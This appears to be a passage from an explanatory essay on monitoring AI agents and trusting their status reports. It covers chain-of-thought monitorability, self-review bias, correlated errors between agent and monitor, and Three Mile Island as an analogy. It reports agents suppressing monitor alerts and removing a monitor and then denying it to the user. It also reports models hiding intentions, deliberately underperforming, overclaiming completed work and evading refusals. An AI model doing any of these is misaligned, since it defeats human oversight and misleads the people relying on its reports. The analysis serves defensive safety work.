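OpenAI paused staff access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the record of the run so far). The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no detection rate and noted that the model didn't always repeat its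 original behaviour in the replays.

"Low severity" partly reflects luck. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept freezing, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before doing anything. On the backup disk's server, a similar command could have stopped the night's backup halfway through.

The new monitor also raised false alarms. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version conservative and has kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how often these happened.

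A related system now covers outside customers who use Astra. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, says it checks for agents that go beyond their instructions in serious ways, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The guide warns, again without giving rates, that the monitor can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. It says a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and it advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Like the monitor for OpenAI's own coding agents, this one might not flag an action until it is complete.

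How a customer's software sends its requests also affects what this monitor can do. If requests carry a lasting link to the earlier conversation, the monitor can follow the run and block further steps. Without that link, the monitor still reads the requests and can send an alert, but it can't assemble them into a complete trajectory or stop the run automatically. The system doesn't cover Chat Completions, an older interface. OpenAI says this is because models can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

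A monitor that sees an agent's complete trajectory may still miss the important part. The long-document results in Kumar and colleagues' study suggest that a language model may gain little from evidence buried in a very long text, and an agent that works for days produces far more text than any of those documents contains.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can reveal things that the actions don't. If the backup agent deletes an old copy, the tool call looks the same whether the agent tested the newer copies or only assumed they worked, but its reasoning might include the words "the newer files are about the right size, so they're probably fine".

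Reasoning is a different kind of evidence from a tool result because the agent produces it. The contents of a directory listing are determined by the backup disk. The harness can guarantee that it recorded the reasoning accurately, but not that the reasoning is complete or true.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much a monitor can gain from reading it. Let X be the task, Z the reasoning, and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the agent's code cheats on a test. Let δ be the increase in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the reasoning as well as the task. Then:

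```
0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )
```

I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning carries about Y beyond what the task shows. Reasoning that carries no such information can't raise a monitor's accuracy, and reasoning that carries 0.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) can raise it by at most 10 percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues also show that reasoning can shape an agent's output without helping the monitor. The backup agent's reasoning might determine the order in which it goes through the folders, which affects everything it does, but contain nothing about whether it will skip the restore tests.

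The lower limit of zero means that extra reasoning never hurts an ideal monitor, which could ignore it. Real monitors can make two kinds of error. They may misinterpret the reasoning and so wrongly predict what the agent will do, or they may understand what the agent will do but misjudge whether it is a violation. Anwar and colleagues expect the second kind to be more common with current models, because a plausible excuse in the reasoning can distract a monitor. Something similar happened with the reference summaries, where a well-written and relevant text made the judge worse. If models learn to reason in a private code, misinterpretation could become the larger problem, and a copy of the agent's model might then be best at reading its reasoning.

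By 2025 there was evidence that training could make a model's reasoning less reliable. In March of that year, Baker and colleagues reported that a model may learn to hide its intentions if training penalises what it writes in its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small model trained on hard mathematics problems. Their scoring system gave full marks to any negative number, right or wrong, and a monitor penalised reasoning that showed signs of exploiting this. The model learned to write reasoning that looked like honest work and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. In other tests, reasoning became less revealing even though training did not penalise it.

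The same researchers partly fixed the problem by adding a reward for reasoning that made the final output more predictable. This kept the reasoning informative and reduced the cheating. The result suggests that the decline isn't inevitable, but it came from a small model on artificial tasks and may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported such a decline in September 2026. According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about its behaviour than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. On average across OpenAI's standard tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw both the reasoning and the actions, but somewhat easier when the monitor saw only the actions.

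Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or nearly empty, and when it was longer, most of the gap disappeared. Astra may also need written reasoning less. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

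The rise in what Astra's actions revealed is only partly good news. In some tests, its final answers explained more openly what had influenced them. In another test, both models carried out a forbidden task and tried to hide it, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding it.

The most useful input depends on the misbehaviour. In the standard tests, the monitor often has to work out why a model gave an answer, and monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same in models that run their text through the same layers several times. In several examples from one small model, more passes led the final answers to leave out what had influenced them, but the reasoning still mentioned it. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, by contrast, the forbidden act was in the tool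 calls, and monitors that saw the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. A strict monitor that saw both missed almost nothing. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage its most urgent rating, and in one example a monitor accepted Astra's claim that a forbidden change was a permitted test.

Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect. If the backup agent fails to find a mislabelled copy, its actions look the same whether it couldn't find the copy or didn't try. Its reasoning could reveal which, but when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately and hide it, the monitors usually missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

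An important qualification to these results is that OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor in most of the evasion tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk is mostly confined to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning. But some evasion was spontaneous. In one test, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor then missed some of its attacks.

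OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, so Astra could have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less or because it wrote less about what it was doing. Tests that score actions avoid this problem. In one, after a safety check refused an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. However, models may behave better when they recognise a test, and Astra's reasoning in the coding simulation mentioned the possibility of a test more than three times as often as Sol's.

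Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the release irresponsible because the best evidence for Astra's good behaviour had become questionable. It quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that monitoring of this kind "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that the company would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor models fell below a certain level, but Transformer noted that this level was unclear.

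## Separateness: whether the monitor must be outside the agent

OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning and actions from outside the agent. Having the agent check itself would be cheaper. Before each deletion, the backup agent could check whether the system would still have a working copy, and the firm wouldn't need a separate monitor.

### The case for letting an agent check itself

Ashby's results don't specify where the regulator has to be. His proofs depend on what it detects and which responses it has, so the number of outcomes is the same whether it is a separate machine or part of the thing it regulates. A heater with a built-in thermostat regulates itself, and so does a body that makes more red blood cells at high altitude. In 1948 Ashby built a machine called the homeostat from four connected bomb-control units, each with a magnet on top. If someone pushed a magnet out of position,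 the units adjusted to one another until it returned, without a fifth unit to supervise them.

An outside monitor also has less information than the agent, since it usually can't use what the model has computed but not written down. It often reacts later, as OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents does, whereas an agent can check itself before it acts.

However, a thermostat that has stuck can't detect that it has stuck. Many water heaters therefore have a separate cut-out, which turns off the heat when the water gets too hot, whatever the thermostat is doing. The argument for an external monitor extends this precaution to AI agents. It has four premises:

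- A fault in the agent can disable a check inside it.
- Training can reward the agent for passing the check instead of for behaving well.
- A model judges its own output leniently.
- An agent and its self-check share causes of error, so they tend to fail together.

Each premise calls for a different kind of separation, and only the last gives much reason to use a different model.

### Faults that disable the check

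Suppose the backup agent has instructions to restore the newer copy of a system before deleting an older one. Each restore takes twenty minutes, and the agent is running late. If it skips the restores to save time, that bad decision also removes the check that would have revealed its consequences.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found severe cases of monitor evasion in around 2 per cent of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it anyway. Others claimed approval that a reviewing agent had never given.

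These examples also show why moving the check outside the agent may not be enough. A software test is already a separate program, but an agent that can edit the test can disable it. A rule in the harness can run on the same computer as the agent and still be safe if the agent has no permission to change it. The premise therefore supports separate permissions, which are already part of the reference monitor's tamper-proof requirement.

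### Training to pass the check

If training rewards the backup agent whenever its self-check finds no problem, the agent can earn the reward by deleting carefully or by producing favourable self-checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in agents that update their own memory and procedures and keep the updates that score well. Passing a safety check shows only that an update meets that check's requirements, which may omit something the user needs. A backup agent could therefore save a fast deletion procedure that worked well on duplicates and later use it on last good copies.

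It can be hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only its test results. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, trained two models to read and reason about rules against covert actions before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI cautioned that the trained models may also have become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real work.

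An outside monitor has the same problem if its verdicts affect training. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals* reported that the monitor was a separate model, GPT-4o, in the March 2025 experiments in which models learned to hide their intentions. Avoiding the problem depends on whether the developer keeps the monitor's verdicts out of training. This is probably easier with an outside monitor, because a self-check is part of the output that training adjusts.

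### Lenient judgements of one's own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models rated the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the self-review conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question.

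In one test, models wrote patches for software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers then ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing scores 0.5. The baseline ratings scored 0.99, compared with 0.92 for ratings given in answer to follow-up questions and 0.89 for ratings given in the same response. Self-review raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones.

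Some of the changes were much larger. In one setting, self-review made a model five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Allowing more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

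Knowing who wrote the patch contributed little to the bias. When the researchers told a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch, its average rating typically changed by less than half a point out of ten. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when they inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the model had written it, and the follow-up question scored 0.99 again. A developer who tested a self-check on a fixed set of examples could therefore conclude that it worked well, even though it would do worse on the agent's own actions.

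To avoid this bias, the harness can copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new conversation and ask the same model the question there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse work from the existing conversation, but it doesn't require a different model or developer. Khullar and colleagues describe the failure as relatively easy to avoid. They tested short exchanges, so the size of the bias after several hundred tool calls is unknown.

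### Programs that fail together

A new conversation does not remove other errors that the agent and the monitor share. The best-known evidence on such errors comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a million runs.

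*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

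Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded in more than 99 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 tests with multiple failures, a figure calculated from the statistic that Knight and Leveson reported.

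The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Recruiting them from two universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

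Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

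### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the original acceptance test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

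Switching to another company's agent often didn't help. The researchers could measure the overlap for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes of isolated programs but couldn't correct a mistake that most of the group had made.

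Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much using different models can help. They tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27 per cent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from different models achieved 44 per cent. Changing the prompt, for example by requesting an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for monitoring, because an agent is more likely to need correcting in unusual situations.

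Models that judge other models' work also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds low, but it meant the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result:

```
10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5
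```

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Replacing a monitor with a more capable model might therefore reduce its errors overall, but leave it sharing a larger proportion of its remaining errors with the agent.

Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The study couldn't separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading, similar training and conventions that the instructions left unstated. If the instructions are unclear, using a different model may not help.

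### How much a shared misreading costs

Suppose a firm labels a backup copy "keep until 04/11/2026", meaning 4 November. In October, an agent reads the date as 11 April and deletes the copy. A monitor that reads dates the same way will approve the deletion.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If the agent errs in 1 per cent of tasks and the monitor misses 5 per cent of errors, there will be 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, of which 5 pass. Now suppose half of the errors come from misreadings that the monitor shares, and that it misses 90 per cent of those. It misses 45 of the 50 shared misreadings and 5 per cent of the other 50 errors, an average of 2.5:

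```
10,000 × 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 47.5
```

So 47.5 errors pass instead of 5. A firm that tested its monitor only on ordinary errors would still measure a 5 per cent miss rate and expect 5 errors to pass.

The same figures can be used to compare possible improvements:

| Change | Errors that pass in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| No change | 47.5 |
| The monitor catches every ordinary error | 45 |
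| A second monitor shares the same misreadings | 45.1 |
| Only a tenth of the errors come from shared misreadings | 13.5 |

The third row assumes that the two monitors miss ordinary errors independently but always miss the same shared ones. The firm could get the result in the last row without a more capable monitor, for example by having the monitor read the expiry date from the backup software's database, where the format is unambiguous, instead of from the label.

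Testing can estimate these rates if failures are fairly common, but it is much less useful when a system must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. If the limit is one joint failure in a billion runs, a million successful tests are far too few to show that a system meets it.

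### Degrees of independence

Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a monitor can be separate from an agent in at least five ways.

| What is separate | On the backup disk | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The same model reviews each deletion in a new conversation | It misreads the label as the agent did |
| Permissions | The agent's account can't edit the monitor or its list of verified copies | The list is wrong |
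| Model | Another developer's model reviews the deletion | Both models have learned the same date convention |
| Information | The monitor reads expiry dates from the database | Someone entered the wrong date there |
| Staff | The legal department writes the rule on preserving evidence | Both departments rely on the same mistaken legal advice |

A monitor can be separate from the agent in some ways but not others. The monitor that OpenAI used on its coding agents in March 2026 ran as a separate process, but Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI had built it with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own models. The rule that protects the last verified copy uses no language model, so it can't share a model's misreading of a label. It also relies on restore tests that the agent didn't carry out. But if the administrator who wrote the agent's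 instructions also wrote the rule, one person's misunderstanding could affect both.

Giving a monitor separate information should mean adding a source, not just giving it less information. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge performed worse without the source article. A monitor would be more useful if it had the transcript and a fact the agent didn't supply, such as the date in the database. This would weaken Zhu and Cai's objection to a critic that shares the agent's misleading context, because the monitor would have some chance of discovering that the context is wrong.

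The last row concerns people inside the firm. Whether anyone independent of the agent's developer should check its claims is a separate matter.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary software work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes them, and a Reuters report in The Standard gives the dates.

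On 3 October, a researcher was using an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researcher told the agent not to post anything there while it searched. A misalignment monitor, which looks for AI behaviour that people didn't intend, then stalled. The agent concluded that the ban on messages didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, and a subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent.

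On 6 October, a user asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system for running models from existing code, without changing the user's own tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work to a subagent, it passed on a looser version of that requirement, and both agents then treated removing the monitor as permitted. The first agent reported that the work was finished but did not mention that the new system had no monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

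OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts its security team, and no automatic control stopped either run. The company had also seen several other agents launch software with its monitoring turned off, though the agents themselves were still monitored.

These cases support the premise that an agent can disable a check, but they show that putting the monitor in a separate program isn't enough, because both agents still had enough access to weaken it. In the Astra case, the monitor's protection depended partly on an instruction that one agent had to pass on accurately to another. A restriction on the agent's permissions would have applied regardless of how the agents interpreted that instruction.

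OpenAI has since changed Auto-Review, a reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work its agents launch, and to automatically terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement. The planned rule may be the stronger protection because it could stop unmonitored work whatever the agent intended, while Auto-Review has to recognise an attempt to disable monitoring.

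### Misunderstanding or a tendency to evade

The benign explanation is that the agents followed their users' instructions too zealously. OpenAI said they had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. One agent had been told not to send messages, and the other had been told to copy existing code. Neither was attacking anything, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* noted that no outside website or service was hacked. An agent that puts the user's latest request above every other requirement might drop a monitor as it would any other component that got in the way.

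This explains the false denial less well. The Astra agent might have lost track of what its subagent had changed, but it had itself considered whether the monitor should stay, and the user's direct question gave it a reason to check. Even if the denial was an honest mistake, the user got a wrong answer to that question.

The more worrying explanation is that the models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. In both cases, the agent had received a clear warning to preserve the safeguard but found an interpretation that let it weaken the safeguard anyway, and didn't volunteer this to the user. If the models do have this tendency, clearer instructions might only lead them to find other justifications.

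Two cases can't establish a tendency, however, and the way OpenAI found them would miss evidence against one. A report about monitoring failures wouldn't include agents that misread an instruction and removed some unrelated component, or agents that kept a monitor they could have removed. The news reports also don't give the number of comparable tasks in which monitoring stayed on.

OpenAI is trying to distinguish what it calls "benign overpersistence" from a propensity to evade monitoring, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. It plans paired evaluations, which could, for example, give an agent two versions of a task that differ only in whether a safety monitor or an ordinary tool is in its way. If agents removed both equally often, the benign explanation would be more plausible. OpenAI will also restart agents from the same point many times to see how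 they continue, and examine the models' internal activity. It says "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

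## Status report: what it is evidence of

The value of a status report as evidence depends first on what would make it true. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, anyone with access to the new system could have checked its answer, which isn't possible in the same way for a claim such as "I'm confident that the system works."

| What the report is about | On the backup disk | What the agent can know | What an outsider can check |
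|---|---|---|---|
| An action | "I ran a restore test on the payroll copy" | The call it made and the result | The harness's record of the call |
| The environment | "The payroll copy works" | What its tools last returned | The copy itself, by restoring it |
| Progress | "I've checked half the copies" | How many it has checked, and the total if its list is complete | The checks in the transcript against the copies on the disk |
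| Compliance | "I left files under legal hold alone" | Whether its actions fit its own reading of the instruction | Whether they fit what the administrator meant |
| The agent's own condition | "I'm confident the copies are good" | Disputed, and a matter for separate experiments | How often such statements prove right over many runs |

Reports about actions are the easiest to check, because the harness records each tool call regardless of what the model writes later. They should also be the easiest for the agent to get right. But in a long run the harness may replace older messages with a summary to save room, and the agent then has only the summary to rely on for its earlier actions.

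Someone who reads only the final report may not realise there is anything to check. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users rated different failures by agents, and the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

### What the backup agent knows

"Remaining copies verified" combines a claim about an action (the agent ran some check) with a claim about the environment (the copies work). Suppose the agent deleted 250 of the 400 copies and then ran the backup software's "verify" command on the rest. The command returned zero, which by convention means a program finished without an error.

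The agent's only evidence that the 150 copies work is that the verify command returned zero. To conclude that they do, it must assume that the command checked the right folder, covered every copy, read the contents instead of just confirming that the files existed, and compared them with a reference known to be good. Some verify commands return zero even when they find no files to check. If the agent reported only what it had evidence for, it would write, "The verify command returned no errors. I haven't restored any of the copies."

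The agent could replace some of these assumptions with evidence by counting the files that the command checked or by restoring one copy from each system. Only restoring a copy tests what the administrator cares about, but it is also slower.

### Mistakes, omissions, overclaims, hallucinations and lies

If the payroll copy later turns out to be useless, people might describe the agent's report in several ways:

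- An *overclaim* asserts work that the agent's own transcript shows it didn't do. For example, the agent checked 90 copies and reported checking 150.
- An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed. The agent checked 90 copies and reported that no check had failed, without mentioning the other 60.
- A *hallucination* contains something that neither the agent's input nor the outside world supports, such as a reference to a verification log that doesn't exist.
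- A *mistake* is a false report that the agent had some reason to think true. It restored all 150 copies, but the restore test can't detect one kind of damage.
- A *lie*, on the usual definition, is a statement that the speaker takes to be false and makes in order to mislead.

These labels can overlap, because some describe how a report compares with the evidence and others describe why the agent wrote it. An overclaim, for example, may be a lie or a counting mistake.

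An outsider can identify an overclaim by comparing the report with the transcript. Identifying an omission also requires judging what the reader needed to know. For a hallucination, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* specifies comparing the report with the agent's input or with knowledge of the world instead. None of these checks depends on the agent's intent. An outsider can often recognise a mistake too, since a transcript full of successful restore tests explains the false report well enough.

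To identify a lie, an outsider needs evidence of what the agent believed and why it wrote something else. The agent's written reasoning occasionally provides this evidence, but it may be incomplete. The Astra agent's denial was false, but the published facts don't settle whether it was a lie.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define unfaithfulness without reference to intent. They call a run unfaithful if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the transcript doesn't support that conclusion. An agent that couldn't open a file and used another source is faithful if it discloses the substitution, and so is one that admits failure. The researchers also trained a detector on the model's internal activity, using labels based on this definition. An alarm is therefore evidence of a mismatch between report and run, but the labels can't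 show whether the agent was lying.

The state of the environment also doesn't determine whether a report about an action is true. If the agent tested none of the 150 copies, "remaining copies verified" is an overclaim even if all of them work. If the agent restored every copy and a disk fault damaged one an hour later, the report was accurate when the agent wrote it.

A report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. In OpenAI's Slack case, the agent told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but left out that it had suppressed the monitor's alerts. A checker who tested only the stated claim would have accepted the report.

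### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known example of a misleading status signal is a light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam, as it was meant to. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff didn't know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

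A light on the control panel came on when the valve's control mechanism received power to open it. When the power went off, the light went off too, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But this showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light about a year earlier, after the same valve had stuck open in another incident.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The pipe below it became very hot, which should have warned the operators, but they were used to high readings there because of a small leak. Steam forming in the reactor was also pushing water into the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The operators took the high water level in that tank to mean that the whole system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The top of the reactor core became uncovered, and the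 core was severely damaged.

Both instruments worked as designed. The light correctly showed that the power was off, and the gauge correctly showed the level in the tank. In general, a status signal describes conditions at the place and time of measurement, and the reader has to infer the rest. During the accident, for example, the printer that listed the plant's alarms fell more than two hours behind events.

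A deletion on the backup disk has several such points. The tool call shows that the model requested the deletion, and the storage service's reply shows that the service accepted the request. A new directory listing shows whether the file has left the folder. Only a measurement of free space shows whether there is room for tonight's backup. *Babysitting AI Agents* paraphrases a user whose agent marked customer-support tickets as resolved before the customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The "resolved" status showed only that the agent had changed the ticket.

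The nuclear industry's remedy was to measure closer to the valve. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, and notes that a "command to close" signal is "not an adequate proxy". After the accident, according to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, the regulator called for every plant's control room to show the valves' position. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated acoustic sensors for this. Steam flowing through a valve is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut, so a sensor on the outside can detect the flow regardless of the command the valve received.

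Even a better sensor can fail, and so can the wiring or the display. DOE (1993), a US Department of Energy standard, therefore advises staff to check a valve's position at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. But local checks have drawbacks, and remote indicators are usually right. In 1985, NRC staff reviewed plants' reports of wrong valve indications and concluded that such errors were too rare to justify relying on local checks alone. The administrator must similarly choose between relying on the agent's report and running a restore test, but nobody has shown that the agent's reports are usually right.

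### The likelihood ratio of a report

To find out how much a report should change a reader's mind, one can compare how often it appears when its claim is true with how often it appears when the claim is false:

```
likelihood ratio = P(report | true) / P(report | false)
```

To get the odds that the claim is true after the report, multiply the odds before it by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. At Three Mile Island, once the power to the valve was off, the light would have been out whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The ratio was therefore 1, and the light gave the operators no evidence about whether the valve had closed, which was what they needed to know.

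Suppose two backup agents each complete 1,000 runs. All the remaining copies work in 800 of each agent's runs, and at least one doesn't work in the other 200. After each run, the agent reports either "verified" or "I couldn't verify the copies".

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" when all copies work | 796 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| "Verified" when a copy is bad | 180 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
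| Likelihood ratio of "verified" | 1.1 | 19 |
| Chance that all copies work after "verified" | 82% | 99% |
| Chance that a copy is bad after an admission | 83% | 83% |

Before reading a report, the administrator could assume an 80 per cent chance that all the copies work. Agent A's "verified" raises this only to 82 per cent, because A writes it after nearly every run. Agent B's "verified" raises it to 99 per cent. Measured in bits, as for the monitors earlier, the administrator's initial uncertainty is 0.72. On average, A's reports remove 0.03 bits and B's remove 0.49.

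Real agents can be closer to A. In the file-review tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs and claimed a complete review in 409 of them. Even if they had made the same claim after every complete review, the claim's likelihood ratio would have been only 774/409, or about 1.9.

The firm can estimate the ratio for its own agent by restoring all remaining copies after a random sample of runs. It shouldn't rely on runs that led to complaints, because those leave out the false reports that nobody noticed. The ratio may change with the task, so an agent that reports accurately on checksums could still be unreliable about restore tests.

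### Why an admission can be worth more

The last row of the table is the same for both agents. Agent A's claims of success are almost worthless as evidence, but when A admits that it couldn't verify the copies, the chance of a bad copy rises from 20 to 83 per cent. A admits this in 10 per cent of bad runs and 0.5 per cent of good ones, or 20 times as often when there is a problem. But A rarely makes this admission, so someone who investigated all 24 cases would find 20 bad runs and miss the other 180.

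Training may make an agent's report of failure stronger evidence than its report of success. If training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, they may learn to write "done" in most circumstances and admit failure only when the evidence is overwhelming. An admission of failure would then carry more weight, as testimony does when it harms the witness's own interests.

That argument applies only to admissions that are rare when the work has gone well. If an agent ended every report with "some copies may have problems", the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Agents can also report limits that they don't have. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* complained that an agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. And if developers began to reward admissions, agents might learn to make them even after work that had gone well, which would make the admissions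 weaker evidence.

### When no report arrives

A missing report can also be evidence if someone was expecting one. Engineers use this in the watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program must keep restarting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer restarts the machine or raises an alarm. This works even though a frozen program can't detect its own failure.

Suppose the backup agent must send a message every half hour. If a working agent misses one deadline in a hundred and a frozen agent misses all of them, a missed message multiplies the odds of a freeze by 100. With no schedule, a working agent might also send nothing for hours, so silence would be only weak evidence of a freeze.

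Monitors have the same problem if they send messages only when they find something wrong. In the Slack case, the agent suppressed the alerts, so people received nothing, just as they would have if there had been nothing to report. If the monitor had also sent an hourly "running, no findings" message by the same route, that message would probably have stopped too, and somebody could have asked why.

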